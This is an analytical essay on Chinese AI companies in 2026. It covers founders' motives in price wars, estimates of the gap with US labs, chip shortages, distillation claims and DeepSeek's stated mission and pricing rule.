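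Lee denied that export controls are the main reason Chinese companies build models that need less computing power. He said they are more frugal by nature because their priorities differ from American companies'. Yet he also said in the interview that the controls had shaped the strategy of building competitive models with fewer resources. The two statements can both be true if Chinese companies were already frugal and the controls made frugality more valuable. The price-cutting in food delivery and solar panels supports him to some extent, because a shortage of American AI chips had nothing to do with either. But charging low prices is different from using little computing power, so the price-cutting doesn't show that Chinese labs would train small models if they could buy all the chips they wanted.

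As an investor and the founder of 01.AI, with a new book to promote, Lee benefits if foreign customers and regulators see Chinese AI companies as ordinary businesses. He is also speaking for founders who often describe themselves differently. Zhang, for example, told Thorbecke that reaching AGI had been Zhipu's mission since 2019. Lee's view of what Chinese companies are for is an experienced investor's judgement of his industry, and we can't treat it as other founders' testimony about themselves.

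Even if he is right, he has described a wish for profit rather than pressure to survive, and he sounds very confident, saying "never doubt Chinese ability to find a way to make money". A company may cut prices out of ambition, because it expects to recover the losses later in a large market, or out of fear, because losing customers this year may leave it without money for the next model.

The two motives should lead companies to behave differently once they have raised money. A company that had been cutting prices out of fear could then afford to stop cutting them, or at least to stop launching cheaper products. Zhipu released a lower-cost model, GLM-5.3-Flash, in August 2026, a month after it set out to raise $4 billion. MiniMax, with its new money, announced that it would keep looking for ways to offer the same performance at lower cost. This looks more like the ambition that Lee describes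 than like panic. But the companies may still fear for their survival in the longer term, since a few good years of funding don't protect a company from losing its customers to a better model.

### Companies that can afford to lose money

Low prices are very weak evidence that a Chinese AI company fears for its survival. If that fear had caused the price cuts, the richest companies should have joined last and most reluctantly. Instead, ByteDance was the first to match DeepSeek on a flagship model in 2024, followed by Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, and Alibaba and ByteDance were still cutting prices in 2026. None of these four companies would have failed without its AI models. They may have feared losing cloud customers or being left out of a new market, which are serious worries, but different from being unable to pay for the next model.

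The pressure to survive explains how the start-ups paid for the price war better than it explains the prices they set. Zhipu and MiniMax listed years before they expected to make a profit. MiniMax's selling and distribution expenses fell relative to revenue, from nearly three times revenue in 2024 to about three-quarters of it in the first nine months of 2025. Alibaba and Tencent had no comparable need to list or cut such spending for the sake of their models. The need for money seems to have determined when the start-ups sold shares and what they cut back on, while their prices followed a market that richer companies had set.

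American labs provide another test, because they also face close competitors and customers who can switch. Until mid-2026 investors expected them to become hugely profitable and valued both OpenAI and Anthropic at nearly $1 trillion. Then Chinese companies released three models in two months that came close to the American ones at a fraction of the price. *AI could end up too cheap to control* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) suggested that frontier AI might become a low-margin business. By July the six most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that lets developers choose between many suppliers, were Chinese open-weight models. Graylin attributed this to price rather than capability.

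Competition is fierce in the United States too, yet people in the American industry still talk about a race for AGI or between nations. So if Chinese founders talk less about winning and more about costs, competition alone can't explain it. Their smaller income is a more likely explanation. Anthropic's annualised revenue passed $65 billion by the end of July 2026, about forty times what Zhipu reported a month later. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public that autumn, so a listing alone doesn't mean a company is in distress. But an American lab that loses a tenth of its customers to a cheaper model still has billions of dollars coming in, while Zhipu would have to ask its investors to make up the lost income.

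## How far behind the founders think they are, and why

American labs also earn more, so they can buy more chips. Few Chinese founders deny being behind, and they usually name a shortage of chips as the main reason. In 2026 they mostly described themselves as catching up with the United States, but disagreed about how far they had to go and whether they could ever take the lead. Tang's company, Zhipu, was trying to catch up before the chip controls began. Hindustan Times reports that when OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, Zhipu set out to produce something as good.

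### The exchange at AGI-Next

On 10 January 2026, two days after Zhipu's shares began trading, the company and Tsinghua University held a summit in Beijing called AGI-Next. Tang Jie, Yang Zhilin, Lin Junyang (then of Alibaba) and Yao Shunyu of Tencent gave talks. All but Yang Zhilin then joined a panel with Yang Qiang, a computer scientist at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. DeepSeek did not take part. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) translates about half of the Chinese transcript.

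The moderator, Li Guangmi, ended by asking how likely it was that the world's most advanced AI company would be Chinese in three to five years, and what would have to change for followers to become leaders. Li did not define "most advanced" in the question or mention AGI or national power.

Yao answered first, calling the probability "quite high" without giving a number. Lin called it "a dangerous question", since speakers on such occasions aren't supposed to pour cold water on everything, and talked about chips and risk-taking until Li Guangmi pressed him for a percentage. "I think it's 20%," he said, adding that this was already very optimistic. Yang Qiang recalled that the internet also began in the United States, and that China caught up and built products like WeChat. Tang gave no probability either. He conceded a gap in research, particularly in companies' labs, but placed his hopes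 in younger researchers and a better business environment.

Press reports changed these answers a little. The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now* put Lin's estimate at "less than 20 percent". He said 20 percent but called that figure generous, so his private estimate may well have been lower. The article also reported that Yao named three to five years as a realistic time for China to catch up. In the transcript, the moderator mentioned that period in a question, and Yao never gave a date.

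Tang's best-known remark of the day, that the gap with the United States might be growing, comes from his talk, not the panel. In ChinaTalk's translation he said "our gap might still be widening", while Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models* (2026) has him say that it "may not have narrowed", a much weaker claim. He reasoned that people had become excited about Chinese open models, but most American models are closed, so success among open models is weak evidence about the frontier. He added that the gap had not narrowed in the way people imagined. He was most likely denying that China had caught up, rather than reporting a trend he had measured.

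Yao's optimism also had limits. Earlier in the panel, Li Guangmi had asked which company in the world was most likely to lead if a new paradigm (a new basic method of building AI) appeared in 2027. Yao, who used to work at OpenAI, answered, "Probably still OpenAI."

### Who has chips to spare for research

Lin's doubts were mainly about compute. He estimated that the United States has ten to a hundred times as much of it as China. He said OpenAI and other American labs put a huge amount of theirs into research on the next generation of models, whereas for his own side "just fulfilling delivery requirements already consumes the vast majority of our compute". Delivery means running models for customers, and the Qwen team had a great many customers through Alibaba's cloud business.

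American labs can spend a larger share of their compute on research, so their lead in research compute is larger than their lead in chips. Suppose an American lab has ten times the compute of a Chinese lab and spends half of it on research, while the Chinese lab can spare only a tenth of its own. (The two shares are invented for the example.) The American lab then has fifty times as much compute for research. If it had a hundred times the total compute, it would have five hundred times as much for research.

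A start-up short of chips needs customers' payments to fund its next model, but a chip that is answering customers' requests can't be used to test new ideas at the same time. Serving customers to survive this year may therefore leave the start-up further behind next year. But Lin had the same shortage at Alibaba, which was in no danger of failing, so a lab can be short of research compute without fearing for its existence.

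Lin did see some advantage in being poor. Rich labs waste chips on training things that turn out to be useless, he said, and have little reason to fit their algorithms closely to their hardware. He wondered whether Chinese companies might go further and design the next model and chip together. Alibaba missed a chance to do this in 2021, when its chip team asked him whether AI models would still use the transformer, the design behind nearly all language models, in three years, which is about how long a new chip takes to produce. He replied that he didn't even know whether he would still be at Alibaba. Transformers remained standard, and he told the audience that he deeply regretted not pushing the chip team harder.

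### Quick to follow, slow to go first

Yao said that few people in China want to work on long-term memory or continual learning (a model's ability to go on learning after its training ends), where nobody knows whether any approach will succeed. More chips would not necessarily cure this weakness. Once somebody has shown that a thing can be done, he said, many talented people in China take it up enthusiastically and often do it better. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, is very hard, but Chinese teams are confident of solving such problems within months because they know a solution exists.

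He blamed the economic and business environment and culture, but thought part of the difference was just time, since OpenAI had started earlier and built up more shared understanding of what was worth trying. He also criticised Chinese labs' attachment to leaderboards. He thought DeepSeek did better than most because it cared less about scores and more about building the right thing and how it felt to use. Lin agreed about caution and said wealthy Chinese investors prefer safe things, whereas rich Americans had put money into early electric cars that leaked and even killed people. Tang was more hopeful and said some younger researchers, including Lin and Yao, now dared to take large risks.

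Commercial pressure could easily produce the caution Yao described. Tang said in the discussion of AI agents that model companies now compete on speed and timing, and that after a failure "half a year may just be gone". Without its share sale, Zhipu would have had money for about two years, so one failed six-month programme would have used up a quarter of that time. Yet Yao was talking about people's preferences as well as companies' finances, and Tencent could afford many such failures.

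His account also shows how a Chinese company could be only months behind and still have a poor chance of taking the lead. A team that can reproduce any proven method within months will always look close, even if it rarely goes first. Lin's 20% is therefore compatible with the much more flattering estimates of the gap in months.

### Liang's figures

At the May 2026 investor meeting, Liang said DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips, most of them delivered in the previous two months, according to Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*. The H series includes the H100 and H200, which are subject to export restrictions. DeepSeek believed it had achieved results comparable to those of the leading American companies with about a twentieth of their computing power.

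Reporters working from the leaked record gave different figures for the time gap. Yicai Global gave 12 to 18 months, with a goal of cutting it to between three and six. Li (2026), in *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI*, gave six to 18 months for China's AI industry as a whole. The wider range may combine remarks about different companies or abilities. Given the transcript's errors, we can say only that Liang put the gap at between six and 18 months. His claim of comparable results also needs care, since a company that is a year behind can only have matched what its rivals could do a year ago.

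His comparison of model sizes is easier to interpret. He said the largest models have about 800 billion active parameters (those used to process each token), while the largest Chinese ones have tens of billions. Li and Wen report that he thought training a model with 800 billion would take 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, not counting any for research. GB300s are newer and more powerful than the H series, so DeepSeek had well under half of what it needed.

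He also told the investors that DeepSeek couldn't train such a model even if it spent all 50 billion yuan from the funding round, 20 billion of which was his own money. That would be 1 million yuan, or about $148,000, for each of 50,000 chips. For both statements to be true, each chip, including the buildings and power to run it, would have to cost more than that. This is conceivable for a company that can't buy the chips openly, but he may also have been exaggerating.

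In Li and Wen's account, Liang said that the differences people see in talent, models and applications can all be attributed to compute. At various points in the meeting, he explained that larger models perform better and can do more, so a lab with more chips can offer products that others can't. He said DeepSeek calculates the largest model its chips can train, rather than choosing the size it thinks best. He also said that people in Silicon Valley may be right that making models larger has stopped helping them, but Chinese labs have never had enough chips to find out.

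Liang thought any shortage of talent would pass. In The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting* (2026), he recalls that people once worried about a lack of pilots, who take a long time to train, but the industry soon had enough of them. He expected AI to follow the same course within two or three years. If people can learn the work that quickly, the lasting difference is the resources they have. Researchers also probably learn things from very large experiments that they can't learn from small ones, which would explain how a lack of chips could look like a lack of skill.

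But some of Liang's own answers don't fit the theory. When an investor asked about the later stages of training, he said the gap was mainly in high-quality labelled data, meaning examples that skilled people have prepared or marked for a model to learn from. American labs had started earlier, while Chinese labs had worked on it seriously for only half a year. He said neither money nor chips limited how fast DeepSeek could expand this work, and that Chinese labs would largely have solved the problem within a year. A little earlier, though, he had said DeepSeek couldn't afford as much labelling as the Americans, and that half its core researchers were labelling data themselves. On either account, a shortage of chips doesn't explain the gap in labelled data.

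He also said that research on continual learning, which he considers the next great advance, needs ideas but very few chips. If he is right, the shortage of research compute that worries Lin would hinder the next breakthrough less than the work of turning it into a large model, and the reluctance to try unproven things that worries Yao would matter more. Liang's explanation accounts better for the size and quality of today's models than for who will invent the next method.

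He expected OpenAI and Google to keep taking turns in the lead, and did not promise investors that DeepSeek would overtake anyone. He thought China's role in the global AI industry would probably be to produce the most at the lowest price. Even if DeepSeek met his goal, it would still be three to six months behind, which suggests he did not believe that being first decides everything.

### The estimates through 2026

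Outside observers gave similar answers. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington, told a committee of the US House of Representatives in April that China's best models trailed the American frontier by "several months or more" (*Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*, 2026). Chan has less at stake in the answer than anyone who runs an AI company.

| Date in 2026 | Who | Estimate | Setting |
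|---|---|---|---|
| January | Tang Jie, Zhipu | The gap might be widening, according to ChinaTalk, or may not have narrowed, according to Geopolitechs | Talk at AGI-Next |
| January | Lin Junyang, Alibaba | 20% chance that the leading company will be Chinese in three to five years | Panel at AGI-Next |
| January | Yao Shunyu, Tencent | "Quite high" chance of the same | Panel at AGI-Next |
| April | Chan | "Several months or more" | Testimony to Congress |
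| May | Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek | 12 to 18 months, according to Yicai Global, or six to 18, according to Li; goal of three to six | Private investor meeting |
| June | Elon Musk | China will not match Anthropic's Fable until the first quarter of 2027 | Public forecast |
| June | Tang Jie | "Won't take that long" | Reply to Musk on X |
| Summer | Industry leaders in both countries | "Just months", according to Hindustan Times | Press interviews |
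| November | Kai-Fu Lee, 01.AI | Six to 12 months for open-weight models, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez | Media interview |

The table shows no clear trend. Lee's range in November is lower than Liang's in May, but Lee compared Chinese open-weight models with those of the biggest American companies, while Liang was talking at least partly about DeepSeek alone. Musk's forecast implied a wait of seven to nine months from June. A founder's estimate of "months" is also imprecise, since it could mean three or eleven.

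### What "months behind" measures

The usual way to measure the lag is to count the months between an American model reaching a certain score on a test and a Chinese model matching it. If an American model scores 60 in January and a Chinese model scores 60 in July, the Chinese lab is six months behind. If American models have reached 80 by July, the Chinese lab still has 20 points to make up, and how long that takes depends on its own progress. The faster models improve, the larger the gap in ability that a six-month lag represents. Musk and Tang were arguing about when Z.ai would match Fable, which is a fixed target, so Z.ai could get there sooner than Musk predicted and still be behind whatever Anthropic was selling by then.

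How far behind a company appears also depends on the test. When Z.ai released GLM-5.3, it said the model matched Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cybersecurity, according to Hindustan Times. A company can close the gap in one field by concentrating on it and still be much further behind in others. Chan found that American models led on a wide range of tests, including mathematics, coding and long tasks that a model carries out on its own.

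Small differences in scores can matter a great deal to a customer. Yao gave the example of a well-paid employee with ten tasks a day. A very good model gets eight or nine right and a weaker one five or six, but the employee doesn't know which ones the weaker model got wrong, so has to check them all. He expected the difference between strong and slightly weaker models to grow in business use. He also said that Claude, Anthropic's model, doesn't always top the programming leaderboards even though everyone knows it is among the most usable.

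Unreleased models make the comparison harder still. Outsiders can pay to test a closed model once it is on sale, but not before. In another invented example, American labs finish their models four months before releasing them and Chinese labs finish theirs one month before, so a lag of six months between releases means a lag of nine months between the models themselves. Published estimates of the gap would be too small whenever American labs hold their models back longer than Chinese labs do. Restrictions on access have a similar effect. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes Fable 5 as the released and safeguarded counterpart of Mythos, so a comparison with Fable may not be a comparison with Anthropic's best model.

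### How much of the catching up is copying

If Chinese labs have learned mainly from American models' answers, their progress depends on American progress, and they can't be expected to pull ahead. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all described large distillation campaigns. According to Chan, these campaigns used networks of accounts to hide their origin. The labs Anthropic accuses include DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot. Swissinfo's *Fundador de DeepSeek señala al acceso a computación como la mayor brecha* reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned of possible sanctions if Washington concludes that Chinese companies used American models' answers without permission.

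Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and would benefit from restrictions on them. But it can see how customers use its accounts, which outsiders can't, and people who work at Chinese developers have given its charge some support. They told Hindustan Times that distillation is common worldwide and that some Chinese companies may do it more aggressively than American ones.

Chan told Congress that the campaigns were serious and the United States should prevent them, but that they did not fully explain the quality of Chinese models. He argued that distillation can improve a model only so much, and pointed to Chinese research that American scientists recognise as original. DeepSeek developed a more efficient form of attention, which is how a model relates the parts of a text to each other, and Z.ai adopted it. Moonshot built another that handles texts of up to a million tokens much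 more efficiently.

A lab can't get inventions like these through distillation, because a model's answers don't reveal how its engineers designed it. The inventions are therefore good evidence that the labs can do original work. They are weaker evidence about where the models' abilities come from, since most of them make a model cheaper to train or run. A lab could design an efficient model itself and still teach it much of its coding or reasoning with answers from American models. So both sides may be right about different parts of the same model.

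Blocking distillation would provide better evidence. If Chinese labs then stayed the same distance behind American ones, distillation can't have mattered much. If they fell further behind, it probably did, unless something else slowed them at the same time. American companies have begun sharing information to prevent distillation, but they are unlikely to stop all of it, so the result may be hard to interpret.

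### Do export controls slow Chinese labs or make them efficient?

The founders say they are short of chips. Liang told investors that a lack of compute kept DeepSeek from training larger models, and Yao named lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips, as one of the main bottlenecks. American-led controls keep the most advanced of these machines out of China. DeepSeek plans to build large computing clusters but has not decided whether to design its own chips. According to The Standard's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit*, Liang hoped to avoid designing them by buying chips "at a reasonable price".

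Chan attributes the shortage to limited capital as well as the controls, and judging by his figures, capital seems to matter a lot. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI in three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone, and the four largest American cloud and internet companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026. Even in an open market, Chinese labs would have had far fewer chips than American labs. Lee also denied that the controls were the main reason for Chinese frugality.

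Scarcity seems to have made the labs more efficient. Liang explained that the less computing a model needs, the larger the model he can train on the same chips, so DeepSeek gives efficiency a higher priority than a richer company might. He told investors that American labs hadn't developed the same skill because they didn't have to. Lin had said much the same in January.

But efficiency doesn't make up for a shortage of chips. If a new method doubles what a lab can get from each chip, a competitor with ten times as many chips gets ten times the benefit once it adopts the method. Chinese labs publish many of their methods, which makes them easier to adopt. Chan notes that American labs and chipmakers are also working on storing models in less precise numbers, a technique Chinese labs rely on heavily. An efficient Chinese lab may keep a price advantage for some time, but it will catch up in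 ability only if American labs are slow to copy its methods or start to gain much less from extra chips.

Some Chinese labs get around the export controls. At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, people in the industry told Graylin and colleagues that Huawei's chips were about two generations behind the best foreign ones. They also said Chinese labs still trained their leading models largely on Nvidia hardware, accessed through partners abroad. Moonshot allegedly used Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Southeast Asia. According to ChinaTalk, Liang said DeepSeek needed Huawei's chips less than larger companies did because it could "acquire some noncompliant chips."

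Supporters of the controls can reply that these detours burden Chinese labs, as intended. Engineers spend time adapting models to Chinese chips, and China may not be able to make a chip as good as the H200 until 2028. Critics say that the controls should have prevented overseas training and more efficient models, and that China will keep what it has learned even if Washington changes its rules. Graylin and colleagues judge that the policy is "working narrowly while losing ground more broadly". Chan likewise thinks that the controls have slowed Chinese AI in the near term but may speed up China's chip industry in the longer term.

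On present evidence, the controls have slowed the labs more than they have helped them. Founders would not keep asking for chips if they thought scarcity had done their companies more good than harm. DeepSeek obtained most of its 20,000 chips quickly, which suggests that the controls have gaps, but Liang says he needs far more.

### What a founder gains by sounding behind or close

A shortage of chips is the most flattering explanation a founder can give investors for being behind, because it implies that the team is as good as any in America and that money will fix the problem. Liang had reason to prefer this explanation, which may have influenced his remarks about talent. But he also told the same investors that the whole round would not pay for a model of the largest size, which hardly helped him raise the money. ChinaTalk points out that a follower also naturally hopes the race is far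 from over. Investors would have little reason to back a company a year behind if they thought the race would end within the year.

Speakers benefit from sounding capable but short of resources when they address officials. Tang told the AGI-Next audience that the government could help by giving talented people more time for real innovation, and Li Guangmi closed the panel with an appeal for more capital and compute for China's AGI industry. The speakers' pessimism supported that appeal. That doesn't mean they exaggerated, and Lin plainly felt the occasion called for more optimism than he could offer.

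American visitors hear an account tailored to them. Several people at Chinese labs told Graylin and colleagues that if Washington really cared about safety, it would let them have more compute, because labs short of it are more likely to cut corners on testing. The argument may be sound, but the labs are also using it to ask for chips. Sounding too close to the frontier could be risky when they talk to Americans, since it gives Washington a reason to tighten the chip controls.

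Customers want to hear that a model is nearly as good as the American ones and much cheaper. This probably explains some of the difference between Tang's January warning to fellow researchers against complacency and his public reply to Musk on X in June. By June he was the public face of a listed company that sold its models abroad. He may also have changed his mind, because Chinese models had improved in those five months. The two remarks don't strictly contradict each other, since a lab can match a particular American model quickly while the best American models move further ahead.

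## DeepSeek's stated mission, and whether its conduct fits

DeepSeek is the hardest company to explain if survival pressure dominates the outlook of Chinese AI founders. Liang has said since 2023 that its goal is AGI, and for three years his hedge fund covered most of its costs. He gave his reasons in two press interviews and again at an investor meeting in May 2026, so we can compare what he said before DeepSeek took outside money with what he said while raising it.

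### Three explanations in three years

Lily Yu's *The Madness of High-Flyer* appeared in May 2023, the month High-Flyer named its new AI company. Yu asked why a hedge fund would want to build large models. Liang answered that AGI was probably one of the hardest things the fund could try next, and that curiosity drove the research. He wanted to test the idea that human thought is essentially a process of language. If so, something like human intelligence might emerge from a language model. He also thought much about GPT-4 was still a mystery, and he hoped to study it while reproducing the model.

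He admitted that this made little business sense. A company can copy a published model in a few training runs, but research requires many experiments and comparisons and costs far more. "If we have to find a commercial reason, we probably can't," he said. He compared High-Flyer's chips to a piano, which a family buys because it can afford one and has people who are eager to play.

High-Flyer's earlier spending supports Liang's account. In 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out, it spent 1 billion yuan on a computing cluster with about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips. Liang told Yu that investing alone would have needed only a few chips. He may have understated how useful they were to the fund, but he could hardly have bought them to profit from the boom that followed ChatGPT.

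The interview also complicates the story that DeepSeek kept investors away on principle, because at the beginning they were at least as reluctant to accept Liang's terms as he was to accept theirs. Liang said he was talking to possible funders, but venture capital firms wanted a product soon and a way to sell their shares, so a company that put research first would struggle to raise money from them. High-Flyer would fund DeepSeek instead, and if necessary he could redirect some of the hundreds of millions of yuan that High-Flyer gave to charity each year.

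By July 2024 he had added a reason that concerned China. He told Yu that for thirty years Chinese technology companies had waited for others to invent things: "We're used to Moore's Law falling out of the sky". He thought the real gap in Chinese AI was between originality and imitation, rather than the year or two people often cited, and that China would remain a follower until it closed that gap. In his view, China lacked the confidence to innovate and the knowledge of how to organise talented people, but not the capital.

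He certainly had an ambition for China, but it was to contribute to technology that everyone uses. He credited generations of Western researchers with progress that China had taken for granted. His argument didn't require China to reach AGI before the United States, and he was relaxed about the date, which he said could be two, five or ten years away. In its introduction to the interview, ChinaTalk points out that DeepSeek's mission statement mentions curiosity and the mystery of AGI but not safety, competition or the stakes for humanity.

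According to Huxiu's transcript, Liang began his remarks at the investor meeting by saying that he and his colleagues had started DeepSeek out of great goodwill towards the world. He said that none of the first few dozen employees had thought about getting rich or listing the company, and that anyone who had would not have joined. DeepSeek has never written down its vision. Liang said he had once admired Jack Welch, the former head of General Electric, and still agreed with him that a company's vision lies in how it behaves, not in a slogan on the wall.

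The national theme was less prominent by then and came up mainly when he discussed Chinese chips. AGI was still the goal, and applications still came second. He also had a new theory of why a company that wants to reach AGI should practice what he called restraint, by holding back from making as much money as it can.

### The argument for restraint

Liang's argument starts from the premise that the AI market will be very large. He supposed that AI might eventually make up 10% of the economy, and later in the meeting he used 20%. He gave both figures as examples, without any calculation, so the premise is a matter of faith, though plenty of AI investors share it. If it is true, a company gives up surprisingly little by showing restraint. The world economy produces more than $110 trillion a year, and a company that took 0.1% of that would have over a hundred times DeepSeek's annualised revenue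 of September 2026.

He then argued that no company can keep such a large market for itself. In the PDF transcript hosted by Gelonghui, a financial news site, he said that a company aiming for 5% of the world's output will lose to one content with 1%, which will lose to one that wants 0.1%. There is a lower limit, because a company that takes too little can't survive. He thought that even intending to take a large share would bring trouble before anyone had earned anything. His example was OpenAI, which he said had believed it could have a monopoly and had met one challenger after another.

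Part of this is ordinary economics, and the Chinese price war supports it. It is much harder to defend as a general law. kuber.studio's *DeepSeeks Plan for AGI is the Costco Hot Dog*, a blog post about the transcript, gives Apple as a counterexample. Apple has had the highest margins in consumer hardware for two decades because people are used to the iPhone and everything that works with it. Anthropic is a counterexample within AI. It charges far more than DeepSeek and had about 65 times DeepSeek's annualised revenue in the summer of 2026.

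The premise therefore holds only while models remain easy to replace. Liang expects them to. He named cost, time and user experience as the only lasting differences between labs, and considered user loyalty the least fundamental. But his own research on continual learning could prove him wrong, because a model would then learn on the job, as a new employee does in the first two months at a company. A customer who had spent two months teaching a model about the business would be reluctant to start again with another, even at a lower price. kuber.studio calls this the best irony in the transcript.

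Liang also believed a company that takes less will keep its staff and make fewer enemies. He said employees cheered in the company's chat groups when DeepSeek cut a price, and that fewer people left than at competing labs. He was willing to help even Alibaba, Zhipu and Moonshot reproduce DeepSeek's work, since DeepSeek published its methods anyway. Two years earlier he had told Yu that researchers feel a great sense of accomplishment when others follow their work.

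This premise has the most evidence, though nearly all of it comes from Liang. The staff had also just received valuable stock options, so restraint alone doesn't explain why they stayed. The claim about enemies is weaker. Liang conceded that competitors would not have welcomed the price cut and that some people did not want DeepSeek to succeed, and said he had chosen investors whose interests were closest to the company's.

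He concluded from all this that restraint makes DeepSeek more likely to reach AGI. His main evidence was the company's success so far. He said it had started with little money, few chips, no reputation and a group of ordinary people, and that he could not otherwise explain its achievements.

His own earlier interviews suggest that a better explanation is DeepSeek's early supply of chips. Yu reported in 2023 that no more than five companies in China had over 10,000 GPUs, the chips on which AI models run, and High-Flyer was one of them. In 2024 he told her that money had never been the problem. DeepSeek was poor by OpenAI's standards, but it began with more chips than almost any other Chinese start-up could get, and that explains its success at least as well as restraint does.

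Liang also gave a simpler version of the argument, which doesn't depend on any law of history. He compared today's business opportunities to sesame seeds and AGI to a watermelon further down the road. DeepSeek would pick up seeds within easy reach, but it wouldn't stop for them. Anyone who believes that AGI is achievable and enormously valuable could agree for purely commercial reasons. Such restraint is a bet on a larger reward later, and Liang himself called it a strategy. He may also sincerely want to be useful, but the argument doesn't require it.

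### The ten-month rule

Liang told investors that DeepSeek sets its API prices so that newly bought hardware earns back its cost in about ten months. He expects Nvidia chips to last about five years, so at these prices the hardware would bring in about six times its cost. He called this a six-fold profit, but subtracting the cost of the hardware leaves about five times that cost.

If electricity and maintenance still cost what he told Yu in 2023, about 1% of the hardware's price each year, they would come to only 5 yuan over five years. DeepSeek has to pay for research, training and salaries, which cost far more, out of the remaining 495 yuan.

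| Case, for 100 yuan of servers | Income per month | Months to earn back the cost | Working life | Total income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's rule, Nvidia chips | 10 yuan | 10 | 5 years | 600 yuan |
| DeepSeek's rule, Huawei chips | 10 yuan | 10 | 3 years | 360 yuan |
| Price doubled, usage unchanged | 20 yuan | 5 | 5 years | 1,200 yuan |
| Outside host with three times DeepSeek's costs, at DeepSeek's price | 3.3 yuan | 30 | 5 years | 200 yuan |
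| Outside host with six times DeepSeek's costs, at DeepSeek's price | 1.7 yuan | 60 | 5 years | 100 yuan |

The six-fold return also assumes that the servers stay busy and that prices don't fall for five years, which is unlikely in this market. If income halved every year, the servers would still earn back their cost in ten months but would bring in only about 2.3 times that cost over the five years. Liang expected the multiple to fall to four or three, which would extend the payback to 15 or 20 months. Insisting on a quick payback is therefore partly ordinary caution, and he mentioned risk and earlier investment as reasons for it.

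An older figure suggests that he described the rule accurately. According to ChinaTalk, DeepSeek published an analysis in February 2025 that put the profit margin on R1's API at 545%, or revenue of about six and a half times the cost.

It is less clear that the rule shows restraint. Liang argues that it does, because DeepSeek could double its prices and customers would use almost as many tokens, so revenue would nearly double. If he is right, the company gives up about as much API revenue as it earns. But some customers would surely move to a competitor, so it probably gives up less. Few businesses recover the cost of their equipment in ten months. When a participant objected that this was too profitable, Liang agreed that DeepSeek had room to cut prices further.

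Liang was confident that other companies couldn't profitably sell access to DeepSeek's open models at his price. Publishing a model doesn't give anyone else the engineering that makes it cheap to run, and he estimated that Alibaba's or Tencent's costs would be several times higher than DeepSeek's.

The table shows that Liang's claim depends heavily on what "several" means. A host with six times DeepSeek's costs would only just recover the price of its servers before they wore out. A host with three times the costs could double its money over five years if prices held. That is a poor return in a market where prices keep falling, but it is still a profit. Liang's claim is therefore true only of hosts that are very inefficient or can't wait long for their money.

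He accepted that hosts could undercut him if he became greedy. Li and Wen quote his example of a company that wants to make a hundred times its costs. A host with costs twenty times higher could still charge much less and make a large profit. So DeepSeek's prices are moderate partly because it publishes its models.

Hosts could also undercut the present price if they became more efficient. A host whose costs were only twice DeepSeek's could charge a third less than DeepSeek and still double its money over five years. DeepSeek makes such efficiency more likely by helping outsiders run its models properly, and American hosts can buy better chips than DeepSeek can. A large cloud company might also accept a slow return, or sell at a loss to attract customers.

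Liang said he wasn't worried, because the market was big enough for everyone and he hoped others would run the models. This is slightly at odds with his remark that the price leaves them no profit. If he is right about their costs, most of them would need a reason other than profit to run the models, such as keeping their data on their own machines.

### What DeepSeek turned down

DeepSeek's chatbot became the most-used AI app in China in early 2025, but it then lost users and ByteDance's Doubao overtook it, according to 鉅亨網's *AI界最強鯰魚！DeepSeek兩年衝出兆元身價 市場為何又開始懷疑？*. Liang told investors that DeepSeek had tried to serve new users well but made no effort to keep them or make money from them. At one point it hardly wanted to maintain the service. He added that the users still wouldn't leave, which was clearly an exaggeration.

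A start-up that feared for its survival is unlikely to have treated its largest ever group of customers this way. Liang said DeepSeek could have tried to compete with ByteDance for consumers, so he regarded staying out as a choice, and he may have been right. But it was also a sensible decision, because competing would have been extremely expensive and ByteDance, a much richer company, was likely to win.

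The decision not to make video models is better evidence, because here the two motives lead to different choices. Liang called video generation a good business but said DeepSeek would stay out of it because it does nothing to make models more intelligent. A company that wanted revenue above all would have been tempted, as MiniMax was. But Liang also pointed out that many small companies had rushed into video after OpenAI showed its Sora model, and had later dropped it. DeepSeek had no existing video business to give up, only a chance of income that might not have lasted.

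His priorities have also changed. In 2024 he told Yu that DeepSeek was betting on mathematics and code, natural language, and multimodality, meaning models that handle images and sound as well as text. By 2026 he described multimodality as a component that was important for consumer products but not part of the main route to AGI, though DeepSeek would still build it. What counts as research and what counts as product is partly a matter of judgement, and a founder can change that judgement when customers want something.

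Liang said DeepSeek tries to limit assigned work to half of an employee's time. In the other half, researchers follow their own ideas with whatever computing power the company can spare. He explained the lack of overtime by saying that people don't think well about research under constant pressure and that a company that attempts few things has less to do. He admitted that many products remained unfinished as a result.

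No employee has publicly confirmed these working conditions, and they may not last. In 2024 he said DeepSeek had no hierarchy or separate departments. Two years later he was creating departments, some with a fairly strict chain of command, because much of the work could not progress without them.

He seemed proudest of cutting the price of V4 Pro to a quarter. But he also said the price had been high because he feared more demand than the company could handle, so the high price had rationed scarce chips. Most of DeepSeek's chips arrived that spring, so by the time it cut the price, it probably had the capacity to be generous. The staff's reaction is more telling, if he described it accurately, because people who cared mainly about the value of their options had little reason to cheer.

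### The money it then raised

DeepSeek used to have a rule of "no fundraising, no IPO, no commercialization", in Sinocism's translation. In 2024 Liang said he had no plans to raise money in the short term. GZERO Media's *DeepSeek says no to outside investment* reports that in early 2025 he was turning away investors, including Tencent and Alibaba, because he feared their money might change DeepSeek's commitment to free and open models. By June 2026 Tencent was the largest outside investor in the company's first funding round.

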